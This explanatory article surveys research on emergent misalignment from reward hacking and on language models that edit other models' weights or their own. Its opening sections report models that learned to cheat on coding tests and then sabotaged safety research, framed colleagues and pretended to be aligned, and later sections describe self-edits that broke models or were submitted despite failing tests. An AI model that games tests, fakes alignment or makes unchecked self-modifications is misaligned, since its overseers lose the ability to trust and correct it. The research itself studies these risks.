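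In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of how learning to cheat affects a model's other behavior. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat and trained it on real coding tasks from the company's reinforcement learning. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. According to CyberScoop, it also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with hackers, framed colleagues and pretended to be aligned. The Decoder reports that the researchers had never trained or instructed it to deceive anyone.

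Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) write in *Conditional misalignment* that further safety training on chat conversations removed the misconduct from chat-like tests, but that up to 70 per cent remained on some tests in which the model worked as an agent. Inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model that cheating is acceptable in this case, did better, cutting misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent. The model still learns to cheat, but the cheating no longer implies bad character, much as insecure code didn't when it was openly requested. Anthropic has said it has begun using the method to train Claude.

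Attempts to repeat the study elsewhere have had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Most of the models learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct was inconsistent. One 7-billion-weight Olmo model framed a colleague in 65 per cent of trials but did little wrong on most other tests. GPT-OSS-120B hardly changed when the prompt described the tricks. Inoculation prompts gave no clear benefit.

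In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) got a clearer result with Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, whereas those trained with inoculation prompts scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. The two teams used different models, tasks and scoring methods, so it isn't clear why their results differ. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a middle case, in which a model trained to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive but gave no malicious answers on their main test.

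Jose and Stastny also tried to protect a model in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws, and its answers then defended this view even in debates. But once it had learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. A model's stated values can therefore be a poor guide to how the next round of training will change them. An agent that interviewed its successor before an upgrade would have the same problem.

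### Tests of skill and tests of conduct

Tests of ability can miss a change in conduct. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which the fish recipes, 20 per cent of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient. The model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, stayed the same, and it gave no misaligned answers to the usual open-ended questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

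The same thing happened with insecure code. When it made up a fifth of the training data and ordinary helpful answers the rest, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time. A prompt that asked for answers in the form of a Python string, which resembles the training data, raised this to 22.3 per cent. Even the control with openly requested insecure code turned out to have a limit. GPT-4.1 models trained on that data behaved well on ordinary questions, but 7.1 per cent of their answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. (In GPT-4o the figure was only 0.3 per cent.)

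Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness in experiments that used supervised fine-tuning. The inoculation prompt could bring the misconduct back, and sometimes an instruction with the opposite meaning could too. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers instead of another model's, misalignment under the original prompt fell from 21.6 to 11.6 per cent. This may be one reason the method works better in reinforcement learning, where models also learn from their own answers.

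A test that counts harmful answers can also overstate misalignment, because a model that has lost some medical knowledge may give dangerous advice without being misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures eight kinds of misconduct separately, compares each model with one trained on matched harmless data, and tracks ability, coherence and refusals. Across 8 models and 13 data sets, models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. Schreiber and Goldstein likewise found that only 5 of the 15 insecure-code runs with some damage showed both broad misalignment and a loss of truthfulness.

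Examining a model's internal activity may reveal misalignment earlier than testing its behaviour. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, while the behaviour test still showed no misalignment. In the experiments with code, that test detected misalignment only when about 75 per cent of the data was bad. But the researchers already knew what kind of misconduct they were looking for, and a developer checking a new model may not. The most practical precaution is to write some test prompts that resemble each part of the training data, which requires knowing what the data contained.

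## Language models that edit another model's weights

In the methods described so far, people chose the formula or the training examples that changed the weights. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT (2026) had a language model decide the changes instead. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of other networks and asked it to work out what the numbers did and write better ones, without gradient steps. They call this weight-space programming.

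Most of their experiments used tiny networks. For example, Astra identified the games that four of these networks played and wrote game-playing networks from scratch. The result that drew the most attention was a repair to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with about 800 million weights.

### Repairing a model that loops

In its thinking mode, Qwen3.5-0.8B writes out its reasoning before answering. It often gets stuck repeating the same few lines, a problem its developers warn users about. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93 per cent of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

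Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to make the model better at mathematics. Astra could analyse the weights in Python and run the model up to 50 times. Astra wrote pairs of short texts, one looping and one not, and used the difference between the model's internal states on them to find a direction associated with looping. TabbyML's online demonstration, *Weight-Space Playground*, shows that Astra subtracted this direction from the output weights of 64 neurons in each of two layers. Each neuron has 1,024 output weights, so the edit changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the model.

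| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

Astra had not been working on instruction-following at all. That score rose because the model had been looping there too.

### What subtracting a direction does

The second grid of an MLP has one column of numbers for each neuron. When neuron $j$ has activity $a_j$, it adds its column $w_j$, multiplied by $a_j$, to the model's internal state. Let $u$ be the looping direction, with length 1. If an edit replaces each column $w_j$ with $w_j - c_j u$, the layer's output changes by

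$$-\Big(\sum_j c_j a_j\Big)\,u$$

The change lies along $u$ for every text, and the neurons' activity affects only its size. This is a rank-one update, like ROME's, except that most of the $c_j$ are zero.

Suppose a neuron's column is (1, 2) and the looping direction is (0.6, 0.8). The neuron pushes towards looping with a strength of 2.2, the dot product of the two. Subtracting 2.2 times the direction from the column leaves (−0.32, 0.24), which is at right angles to the direction, so the neuron no longer pushes either way. Subtracting twice as much from the original column leaves (−1.64, −1.52), and the neuron now pushes against looping as hard as it used to push towards it. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) describes Astra's edit as a reversal of this kind.

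Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that the edit amounts to steering, the technique OpenAI's researchers used with the toxic persona feature, except that the strength of the steering depends on what the model is processing. They made the edit more effective by training the numbers that set this strength.

The algebra guarantees only that the edited layer's own output stays the same in every direction other than $u$. The edit may still damage a useful ability that also relies on $u$, and later layers can turn a shift along $u$ into shifts in other directions.

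### A hidden ability, not a new one

The small Qwen model could already do much of this mathematics. With thinking mode off, which is the default, the unedited model scores 44 to 52 per cent on MATH-500 at the same token limit, according to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026). The edit therefore raised thinking mode to roughly the level of the default mode. Takehi and colleagues say that the edit removed an obstacle and added no ability. They also had Astra edit Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, and its maths score rose from 6.8 per cent to at most 7.7 per cent.

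Letting Astra run the model more often didn't steadily improve the result either. In *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026), the IFEval score was 49.0 per cent when Astra was allowed 10 runs. With 25 runs, IFEval was only 39.9 per cent and MATH-500 was 14.1 per cent. Both scores were far higher with 50 runs. Astra made only one attempt at each limit, so much of this variation could be luck.

It is also unclear how much the repair needed a language model. Astra spent about eight hours choosing which weights to change and by how much. Barry found that linear programming, a standard optimisation method, could make the same repair in a couple of one-minute calculations while changing an eighth as many weights.

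Takehi and colleagues didn't compare Astra's edit with ordinary training, but *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) did. Syed trained between 140 and 139,750 of the model's weights on the model's own correct answers, which took 2 to 9 minutes on one processor. At the full token limit, the best of these trained edits scored about 46 per cent, compared with 52.1 per cent for Astra's. At a limit of 4,096 tokens, the trained edit did better, scoring 39.5 per cent to Astra's 6.7. Combining Astra's edit with a half-strength trained one gave 62.2 per cent at the full limit, so each must have fixed something the other didn't.

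### Sixteen searches

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, ran a larger test of the method. They had Astra edit Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-9B for each of seven benchmarks, then repeated the maths search twice on the smaller model, for 16 searches in all. Astra could send the model 50 requests per search and could get hundreds of answers from a single request. It saw only practice questions, and at the end it chose between its best edit and the original weights. The researchers then compared the edited and original models on held-out questions.

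The practice gains in the table are the best Astra saw. All figures are in percentage points, and an asterisk means Astra kept the original weights.

| Benchmark | Small model, practice | Small model, held-out | 9B model, practice | 9B model, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | +43.75 | +29.45 | +29.69 | −0.35* |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | +13.67 | +4.42 | +6.25 | +1.01* |
| MedXpertQA (medicine) | +17.19 | +0.24* | +6.82 | −1.11* |
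| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | +7.94 | +0.90* | +4.63 | −0.74* |
| IFEval (instructions) | +43.75 | +36.72 | +13.89 | +1.85 |
| SciBench (scientific problems) | +29.76 | +17.11 | +12.50 | +3.03 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | +38.89 | 0.00 | +16.67 | +1.54 |

The practice gains are nearly always much larger than the held-out gains, partly because Astra tried many edits on small batches, and the best of many scores usually includes some luck. The small model's gain of 43.75 points in mathematics was measured on 48 problems. On 1,152 fresh practice problems, the same edit gained 31 points, close to the held-out result.

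An edit to the 9B model gained 29.69 points during practice but lost 0.35 points on MATH-500. The model already solved 97.7 per cent of those held-out problems, so it had little room to improve. Astra had rejected the edit without seeing them.

It kept the original weights in six of the 16 searches. In one of those six, an edit for medical questions reduced the number of answers cut off by the token limit from 502 to 296, but correct answers fell slightly, from 1,376 to 1,356 out of 3,072. If the editor had measured only the number of cut-off answers, it would have kept that edit.

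### How 1,023 numbers changed a model

The best maths edit changed only 1,023 stored numbers, all in the column of neuron 507 in the last layer. Astra took the model's output embeddings for words that express doubt, such as "Wait" and "Maybe", and subtracted those for words that signal progress, such as "Therefore" and "Next". It then subtracted the resulting direction from the neuron's column. When the neuron is active, the edit makes the doubting words less likely.

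Astra also checked whether this particular direction mattered, using 48 problems and a limit of 8,192 tokens:

| Change to the model | Problems solved, out of 48 |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Chosen direction subtracted from neuron 507 | 20 |
| Random direction of the same size | 10 |
| Neuron 507 switched off | 4 |
| Chosen direction added instead, at half strength | 0 |

So the direction mattered, although the test included only one random direction. The choice of neuron mattered too, since an earlier attempt to redirect a different neuron in that layer left the model solving only one problem.

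On the 1,152 fresh problems, the number of correct answers rose from 126 to 484. The edited model gained 377 correct answers and lost 19, so it kept only 107 (85 per cent) of the original 126. Chance probably explains some of the losses.

The two repeat searches edited the same grid. One changed about 1.04 million weights and gained 5.00 points on MATH-500, while the other changed 1.98 million and gained 27.30 points. This is further evidence that the number of changed weights is a poor predictor of the effect. A single search is also a poor guide to what the method can do.

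Some edits helped on tasks that Astra hadn't been working on. The small model's maths edit raised its scores by 3.03 points on GPQA Diamond, 12.18 on IFEval and 20.10 on SciBench. It improved the SciBench score more than the edit made for SciBench did, which makes sense if both edits mainly stopped the model from looping. The maths edit didn't help on SciCode, where the model still solved none of the held-out problems. Hu and colleagues also report that some edits made the model worse at other tasks.

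### Scoring a repair and its side effects

*WeightBench* is a set of 42 weight-editing tasks with a score that takes side effects into account. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, calculate it as

$$S = G\;e^{-2.23D}\,(1-0.1\,u)\,(1-0.1\,c)$$

For repairs, $G$ is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved, and $D$ is the drop in score on other benchmarks. A 10 per cent drop cuts the score by 20 per cent. The last two factors lower the score by up to 10 per cent each as the edit uses up its allowances for size ($u$) and computation ($c$). An edit that achieved 60 per cent of the possible improvement but caused a 10 per cent drop on other benchmarks would score 0.48 before these last two deductions.

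The penalty is fairly lenient towards severe damage, since an edit that caused a 50 per cent drop would still keep a third of its score. $D$ is also a net drop, so gains can offset losses and make the damage look smaller.

Marasini and colleagues tested five models, three of which are shown here:

| Kind of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol | DeepSeek v4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading weights (10 tasks) | 0.744 | 0.928 | 0.470 |
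| Repairing a network (13) | 0.404 | 0.571 (9 tasks only) | 0.187 |
| Telling impossible edits from hard ones (5) | 0.492 | 0.260 | 0.181 |
| Writing a network from nothing (6) | 0.829 | 0.863 | 0.000 |
| Compressing a network (8) | 0.207 | 0.220 | 0.238 |

The models did much worse at repair than at reading or writing. GPT-6.1-sol had a higher repair score than the others, but the scores are not comparable because it skipped the four tasks that involve reasoning loops. Opus scored above zero on three of those four, the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 on one, and the other models on none.

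The results for impossible edits are directly relevant to the Qwen and Gemma experiments. In these tasks, an agent has to decide whether a model lacks an ability or has one that is blocked, as Qwen did. If the model lacks the ability, the agent should leave the weights unchanged. All three Claude models scored between 0.485 and 0.500 on every task, about what guessing would give. An agent that can't tell the two cases apart may keep changing weights to unblock an ability the model doesn't have, and each attempt could damage something else.

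The scores are rough. The Claude models made two attempts per task, while the others made one. An automatic audit also checked for forbidden methods, such as secret gradient training, and scored suspicious runs as zero until someone reviewed them. It flagged 11 of 77 runs for Opus and 13 of 42 for DeepSeek. Nobody had reviewed these runs when the paper came out, so the true scores may be higher. Astra was not tested.

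### Understanding or search

A model editing another model's weights could find a good change by working out what the weights do, or by trying many changes and keeping the best one. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objects that Takehi and colleagues don't clearly distinguish the two. Astra read raw numbers without tools in some of their experiments, but in the Qwen repair it wrote programs and ran the model repeatedly.

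Experiments in which a language model reads another network's weights are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers as text, with no tools. Opus was good at local arithmetic. It worked out that one network had stopped training after about three steps. In another, trained on the well-known image dataset CIFAR-10, it found that four of the ten outputs formed a separate group. Those four were the vehicle classes, and the other six were animals.

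Ahmed then renumbered that network's outputs. Opus found the group of four in its new position but still named the classes in CIFAR-10's usual order, so it misinterpreted all nine pairs of classes it tried to interpret. Opus also mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57 per cent accuracy for one trained on animal photographs, and identified the output for trees as "frog". It seems to have calculated real patterns and then labelled them using data sets it remembered. Most of these tests were single runs, and Ahmed did not test editing.

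In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute (2026) confirmed that Astra and Opus could name the original games from the weights, and that neither did better than chance when the weights were shuffled. But on three new games, Astra mostly recovered where things were on the board and missed how the game worked.

They also found that the networks Astra writes are essentially ordinary programs translated into weights. Two models turned its network for the game Breakout back into Python code that chose the same move in all 49,189 positions tested. When Astra wrote networks to recognise handwritten digits, which no short program does well, it averaged 50 per cent, while simply comparing each image with the average image of each digit scored 82 per cent. Being able to write a network like the Breakout one therefore doesn't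 imply an understanding of trained weights.

Yao (2026), in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, replaced the editing language model with a fixed procedure. The procedure looks for abnormal weights or internal states, applies one of a few standard corrections, and restores the old weights unless fresh tests show a gain without too much loss elsewhere. In 18 trials on a damaged image model, it chose the right correction 15 times, while a 27-billion-weight language model with the same tools did so 6 times. On Qwen3.5-0.8B, with a limit of about 1,000 tokens, the procedure raised the GSM8K score from 14.1 to 52.3 per cent.

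That comparison is somewhat unfair to language models, because the opponent was far weaker than Astra and the procedure's tools suited most of the faults. The procedure missed all three cases in which someone had planted a hidden trigger in the model. But the comparison does show that finding and fixing some kinds of fault doesn't require understanding the particular model.

Yao also proves that no editor can make a model answer two different questions differently by changing one linear layer if the earlier layers give both questions exactly the same internal state. The edited layer can only recombine the information it receives from those earlier layers. This may partly explain why edits to a few late weights can bring out an ability the model already has more easily than they can create a new one.

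The best evidence that a language model can understand the weights it edits comes from a smaller experiment by Takehi and colleagues. A network that drove a simulated car had to back up before jumping over a strip, and it failed in all 256 attempts. Astra read the weights without tools and changed 3.5 per cent of them in a single edit, after which the car succeeded in all 1,024 attempts. This success is hard to attribute to trial and error, though the experiment involved only one edit to a small network.

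Language models that edit another model's weights are probably best described as doing "guided search". Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, says that Astra repaired Qwen by following the steps a competent human researcher would have taken. Astra knew enough about language models to propose sensible edits, but it needed tests to find out which ones worked. An editor that relies on tests in this way can't reliably predict an edit's side effects, so it will notice only the damage it tests for.

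### When small edits do harm

*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence on side effects. Skianis and Likas asked four leading models, including Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, to edit weaker models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. The editors received 16 examples of a task, such as giving a word's opposite, and had to make the weaker model do the task without examples in its prompt. The 0.5-billion-weight model was about as accurate after a completed edit as after fine-tuning.

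Across all the edited models, larger edits were more likely to damage general language ability:

| Weights changed | Edits that raised perplexity by more than 5% |
|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | 0 of 44 |
| 100,000 to 10 million | 4 of 41 |
| Over 10 million | 5 of 14 |

Fable 5.1's edits to a 7-billion-weight model changed at most 0.001 per cent of the weights and had no measurable side effects. Gemini 4 Argon made much larger edits to the bigger models, and one of those edits raised a 14-billion-weight model's perplexity from 4.8 to over 10,000.

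The small edits were safe mainly because of how the editors built them, so this result doesn't contradict the evidence that the number of changed weights is a poor guide to damage. The simplest edits used a few neurons that became active only when the prompt had the right format and were almost inactive on ordinary text. Skianis and Likas also wrote a simple script that added the same push to every text, and it nearly tripled perplexity even though it changed only 896 weights.

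Perplexity also didn't reflect some of the damage. Gemini's edits to the 0.5-billion-weight model lowered its accuracy on the other five tasks by an average of 13 points, even when the prompt included examples, but only two of those 16 edits raised perplexity by more than a point. Two of the 16 changed just 4,478 weights.

The researchers had told the editors that they would measure damage to general language ability, but had not mentioned testing the other tasks. Prompt wording showed the same pattern. Astra's edits averaged 32 per cent accuracy across four wordings when it was told of only one, and 78 per cent when it was told that all four would count, although accuracy on the original wording fell from 93 to 84 per cent.

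## Language models that change their own weights

A language model can change its own weights indirectly, by writing material for its own fine-tuning, or directly, by writing new values into them. If it makes a mistake, it could lose the abilities it needs to notice and undo that mistake. Astra did not face this risk when it edited a small Qwen model, because it was changing another model's weights.

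### Writing its own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, a method in which a model changes its weights indirectly, by writing its own training data. SEAL has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a new passage and writes a "self-edit", a list of statements that follow from the passage. A training program fine-tunes the model on the passage and the list, then asks it questions about the passage without showing it the text.

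The outer loop teaches the model to write more useful lists. The model writes five lists for each of 50 passages, and the program trains three separate copies of the model on each list. For each passage, the program keeps the list that led to the most right answers, then fine-tunes the model to write more lists like the ones it kept. Each round needs 750 short training runs, which took about six hours on two processors.

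| What Qwen2.5-7B trained on | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own list, before the outer loop | 39.7% |
| The passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and its own list, after two rounds of the outer loop | 47.0% |

Changing the prompt achieved some of this gain without any outer-loop training. The model scored 49.4 per cent when prompted to rewrite the passage in several ways instead of listing its implications. Two rounds of the outer loop then raised that to 55.6 per cent.

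A self-edit can also include training settings. In a second experiment, Llama 3.2 1B chose its own learning rate, number of passes over the data and ways of varying the examples for a set of visual puzzles. After outer-loop training, 72.5 per cent of its choices led to a correct answer, up from 20 per cent. However, the test used only eight puzzles, and the researchers had picked ones that the model could solve with good settings.

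To see what happens when self-edits accumulate, Zweiger and colleagues gave the model eight passages in a row and kept every change. After each passage, they retested the model on all the passages so far. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined, although the model never collapsed. This decline would be expected because the outer loop rewards only answers about the current passage and doesn't penalize self-edits that damage everything else. The researchers suggest lowering the reward when earlier tasks get worse. Self-generated replay, which preserved old abilities in Cho and colleagues' experiments, might help too. The retests covered only the passages, so they don't show whether the self-edits also harmed unrelated abilities.

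### The same tools at four sizes

In SEAL, the model chooses what to learn, but gradient steps determine how the weights change. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) removed the gradient steps and had models write the new values themselves, which they call self-rewriting. Takehi and colleagues had already used one model to edit another's weights this way.

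In one experiment, four sizes of Qwen3.5, with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights, had the task of getting better at mathematics. Each model started with its own graded answers to 256 practice problems. It could read and change its weights in Python up to 200 times and request up to 20 runs of the network. A run could return the model's internal states or perform a paired test, in which the edited and unedited versions answered the same problems with the same random seeds. The edits affected only these runs, and the model that wrote the code kept its original weights throughout the session.

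| Session | Code runs that failed | Paired tests | Outcome | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 90% | 0 | Made no edit | No change |
| 4B | 12% | 17 | Withdrew its edits | No change |
| 9B | 37% | 18 | Submitted an edit | 47.5% → 0% |
| 27B, first session | 25% | 5 | Withdrew its edit | No change |
| 27B, second session | 12% | 15 | Submitted an edit | 57.2% → 58.3% |

In all four models, the visible problem was that many answers ran out of tokens. The 2B model wrote that it was "a text model without actual neural network weights" and never changed anything. The 4B model guessed and kept adding edits, even though in each of its paired tests the original solved 40 to 50 per cent of the problems and the edited version solved none. It withdrew the edits only at the very end.

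The 9B model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, a mistake human testers could also make. These tests could not show whether the edits made it fail problems it had previously solved. The model concluded that its changes had made things worse or had no effect, and submitted them anyway. The edited model answered every new problem with garbled text until it ran out of tokens.

The 27B model compared its internal states on 20 answers that had finished and 20 that had not. The difference between the two averages gave it a direction, $u$. It then used a formula that the researchers had supplied as a tool:

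$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \alpha\,uu^{\top}W$$

This multiplies the part of the grid's output that lies along $u$ by $1-\alpha$ and leaves the rest unchanged. The model first tried late layers, where the two kinds of answer differed most, but its tests showed that these edits mostly did harm. It ended up using $\alpha = 0.05$ in layer 8, which weakened that part of the output by 5 per cent.

Fan and colleagues conclude that models gain the ability to rewrite themselves as they get larger. The 27B model clearly used its test results better than the others did, but the comparison rests on one or two sessions per size. The 27B model also withdrew its edit when it had the same limit as the smaller models, 16,384 tokens per answer. It succeeded only after the researchers lowered the limit to 4,096 tokens, an advantage none of the smaller models had. The lower limit made tests faster and let the 27B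 model run three times as many.

### The edit that gained 6.6 points

The researchers then ran eight more sessions with the 27B model under stricter rules. They set aside 300 practice problems that the model could not see. When the model selected an edit to keep, their program tested it once on 256 of these problems, and the model then chose whether to submit it. The model withdrew in five of the eight sessions, three times because every edit it tried had failed its own tests and twice after the program's check. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, for the five edits that reached the check.

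| Session | Edit | Check | 490 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time-step bias raised by 3.0 in 7 layers | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | One direction reversed and amplified in layer 63 | +6.6 | +4.0 |
| 5 | Decay rate changed in layer 62 | +0.2 | Withdrawn |
| 6 | Decay rate changed in 9 layers | +0.2 | Withdrawn |
| 8 | Time-step bias raised by 0.5 in 48 layers | +2.5 | +6.6 |

In the best edit, from session 8, the model added 0.5 to the time-step bias in the 48 of its 64 layers that use linear attention. These layers keep a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token, and the bias helps set how quickly old material fades from that summary. According to the model's own explanation, the edit makes old material fade faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often.

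Accuracy on the new problems rose from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent, while the share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6 to 26.1 per cent. An unfinished answer counts as wrong, so the original model got about 86 per cent of its finished answers right (57.2 ÷ 66.4). The figure is also about 86 per cent for the edited model (63.8 ÷ 73.9) and for the edit from session 2. The edits raised accuracy by letting the model finish more often, and there is no sign that its finished answers became more reliable. Astra's repair of the small Qwen model similarly removed an obstacle without adding ability.

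Although the model improved overall, it lost about 8 per cent of its earlier right answers. With eight attempts at each problem, 182 answers were right only before the edit and 439 only after it. Some of the loss is chance, because the researchers found that the same model with the same seeds doesn't always give the same answer.

The check was only a rough guide. Its standard error was 1.2 points, and it used a quarter of the final test's token limit. The edits from sessions 1 and 8 both gained 2.5 points on it but had very different results on the new problems. The check was still useful for rejecting the edits from sessions 5 and 6, which had done almost nothing.

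### What the tests left out

Fan and colleagues tested the self-edited models only on held-out mathematics problems, so it is unknown whether the edit from session 8 affected the model's factual knowledge, its ability to follow instructions or its refusals of harmful requests. These effects are a particular concern with this edit because it changes how 48 layers retain earlier text, whatever the text is about. If the edit does make old material fade faster, a useful test would be whether the model can still use a detail from the beginning of a long document.

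The sessions also don't show self-edits building on one another. Every session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the one before, so the rising scores of 57.8, 61.3 and 63.8 per cent come from three separate edits of the same model. The paper describes a model whose accuracy only rises over eight sessions, but the order of the scores was luck, since the sessions differed only in their random seed. If session 8 had come before session 2, the model in use would have got worse, because the check compared each new edit with the original weights and not with the best edit so far.

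The models also didn't have to run on the weights they had changed. Each edited a test copy, so an edit that ruined the copy left the editor as capable as before, and the 4B model could break its copy 17 times and still withdraw. Anyone building such a system should probably take the same precaution, but it means these sessions can't show whether a model would recognise damage to its own judgement.

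A model's decision to withdraw an edit may not take effect. In the 27B model's first session, the program did not run the code in the model's final message, so the edit the model had decided to drop was still saved. The researchers counted the edit as withdrawn, but a system that loaded its saved weights automatically would have used it.

### Repairing a damaged copy

A self-edit may fail because the weights contain no fault that an edit could fix, so Fan and colleagues deliberately created a fault in a copy of the 27B model. They overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix in layer 30 with random numbers that had 200 times the spread of the matrix's normal weights. The copy then solved none of its test problems. Noise with 20 or 60 times the normal spread in the same rows had done little or no harm.

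The intact model had to repair the copy, knowing only that some values were corrupt. It first guessed that the fault was in the earliest layers, but its tests showed that edits there didn't help. It then compared the largest weight with the median weight in each of many output grids. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged grid and at most about 162 in the others. The model wrote a rule that capped every weight at 15 times its grid's median, and applied it to the damaged grid and 19 healthy ones.

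| Version of the 27B model | Problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Intact | 58.5% |
| Damaged | 0% |
| After the model's whole repair | 33.0% |
| After its change to the damaged grid alone | 55.0% |
| After its changes to the 19 healthy grids alone | 0.5% |

Changing the damaged grid was enough to bring the copy almost back to normal, even though it restored none of the original values. The other 19 changes then lowered its score by 22 points. The model had unintentionally damaged a copy of itself, and its tests were poorly suited to detecting this. They compared the repaired copy with the damaged one, which solved nothing, so any edit that helped at all looked entirely beneficial. Testing each part of the repair separately would have exposed the problem, and the researchers later instructed the model to do that in the eight sessions.

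The smaller models could not repair their copies at all. The 9B model's code once printed the spread of the weights in each grid. The damaged grid's spread was about eight times that of any other, but the model didn't mention it.

The repair had one broader test. The 27B model used only written mathematics problems to make it, but the repaired copy's score on six sets of questions about images also rose, from 7.3 to 70.2 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for the intact model. This makes sense because the fault affected everything the model did. The researchers never tested the self-edits on images, so this result is not evidence about their side effects.

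The model doing the editing in this experiment was undamaged and was working on a broken copy. A model with the same damage to its own weights could not have written any working code, so it would need an intact copy or outside help to recover.

### Four nights of household tasks

Two days later, a group with the same lead author published *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of repeated rounds of weight edits. The same 27B model controls an agent in a text simulation of household chores, such as cooling a mug and putting it in a cabinet. It works through tasks by "day" and edits its weights at "night". This time, each night's edits start from the weights left by the previous night, and the model also reasons with those weights.

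The agent's main fault was deliberating too long. On nearly half of its steps in new tasks, it reached the 512-token limit before naming an action, which wasted the step. On the second night it found a direction that separated short replies from long ones. Its first edit to layer 16 along this direction seemed to make replies longer, so it reversed the sign. In the final edit, it multiplied the component of the layer's output along this direction by 11, which is the earlier formula with $\alpha = -10$.

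Wasted steps fell by 6.3 percentage points on 256 reserved tasks, and the agent kept the edit. On new tasks, wasted steps fell from 45.9 to 39.5 per cent, and the share of tasks it completed rose from 41.6 to 45.2 per cent. In 15.5 per cent of paired attempts, only the edited agent succeeded, and in 11.9 per cent only the original did. Many of these split results must be due to chance, since each attempt involves dozens of random choices.

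It was the only edit the agent kept in four nights. On the first night, nothing the agent tried helped. The third night started from the edited weights, and none of the 14 paired tests showed a clear improvement. On the fourth, the agent withdrew an edit that had looked good in its own tests but showed no gain in the check.

No weight changed after the second night, so the agent had no opportunity to lose what it had gained, though the paper describes the result as stable, continual self-improvement without collapse. The experiment doesn't test a second edit on top of the first, which is where accumulated damage would begin. The edited model could still write code, run experiments and reject a bad edit, so the change hadn't obviously harmed its ability to do this work. All the formal tests were household tasks.

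The researchers also contributed to the stability. On the first night, the agent typically compared versions on only 16 tasks. From the second night on, the rules required at least 64 tasks if the agent tested only the opening steps of each, and the program labelled small differences as noise. A 9B agent given the same tools wrote 154 programs and never asked for a test. Its edit was not used because the program ran the check anyway and the agent then withdrew.

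Even a check like this could let damage build up over many nights. It allows an edit if wasted steps clearly fall and completed tasks don't clearly fall. For the edit the agent kept, the standard error for completed tasks was 2.1 points, so the check would often have missed a true loss of 3 points. The slightly worse agent would then become the baseline for the next night's edits. If ten edits each lowered the completion rate by 3 points, the total loss would be 30 points, perhaps without any edit failing the check. Comparing each new version with the original weights as well would reveal the decline much sooner.

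### Drift in what nobody measures

A self-improving system can also drift in ways that its own tests don't cover. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) followed Qwen3-8B through up to 20 cycles of self-improvement on 189 tasks. Average quality rose by 18.3 per cent in coding and 16.8 per cent in mathematics, and the model broke none of the rules for those tasks. On questions that test truthfulness, quality rose by only 3.8 per cent, and the model broke the rules 170 times, most often by inventing facts.

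This is weak evidence about weight changes, because the paper is mainly about models that criticise and revise their own output, and its figures are not always consistent. For example, it gives the share of tasks that settled on a stable result as 27.5 per cent in one place and 91.5 per cent in another. The pattern is still plausible, since a program can check whether code runs much more easily than it can check whether a fluent answer is true.

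Training on self-written material could also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, as training on harmless instructions did in Qi and colleagues' experiments, or cause emergent misalignment. Zweiger and colleagues did not test for either effect. They used small models, one of which had never been trained to follow or refuse instructions.

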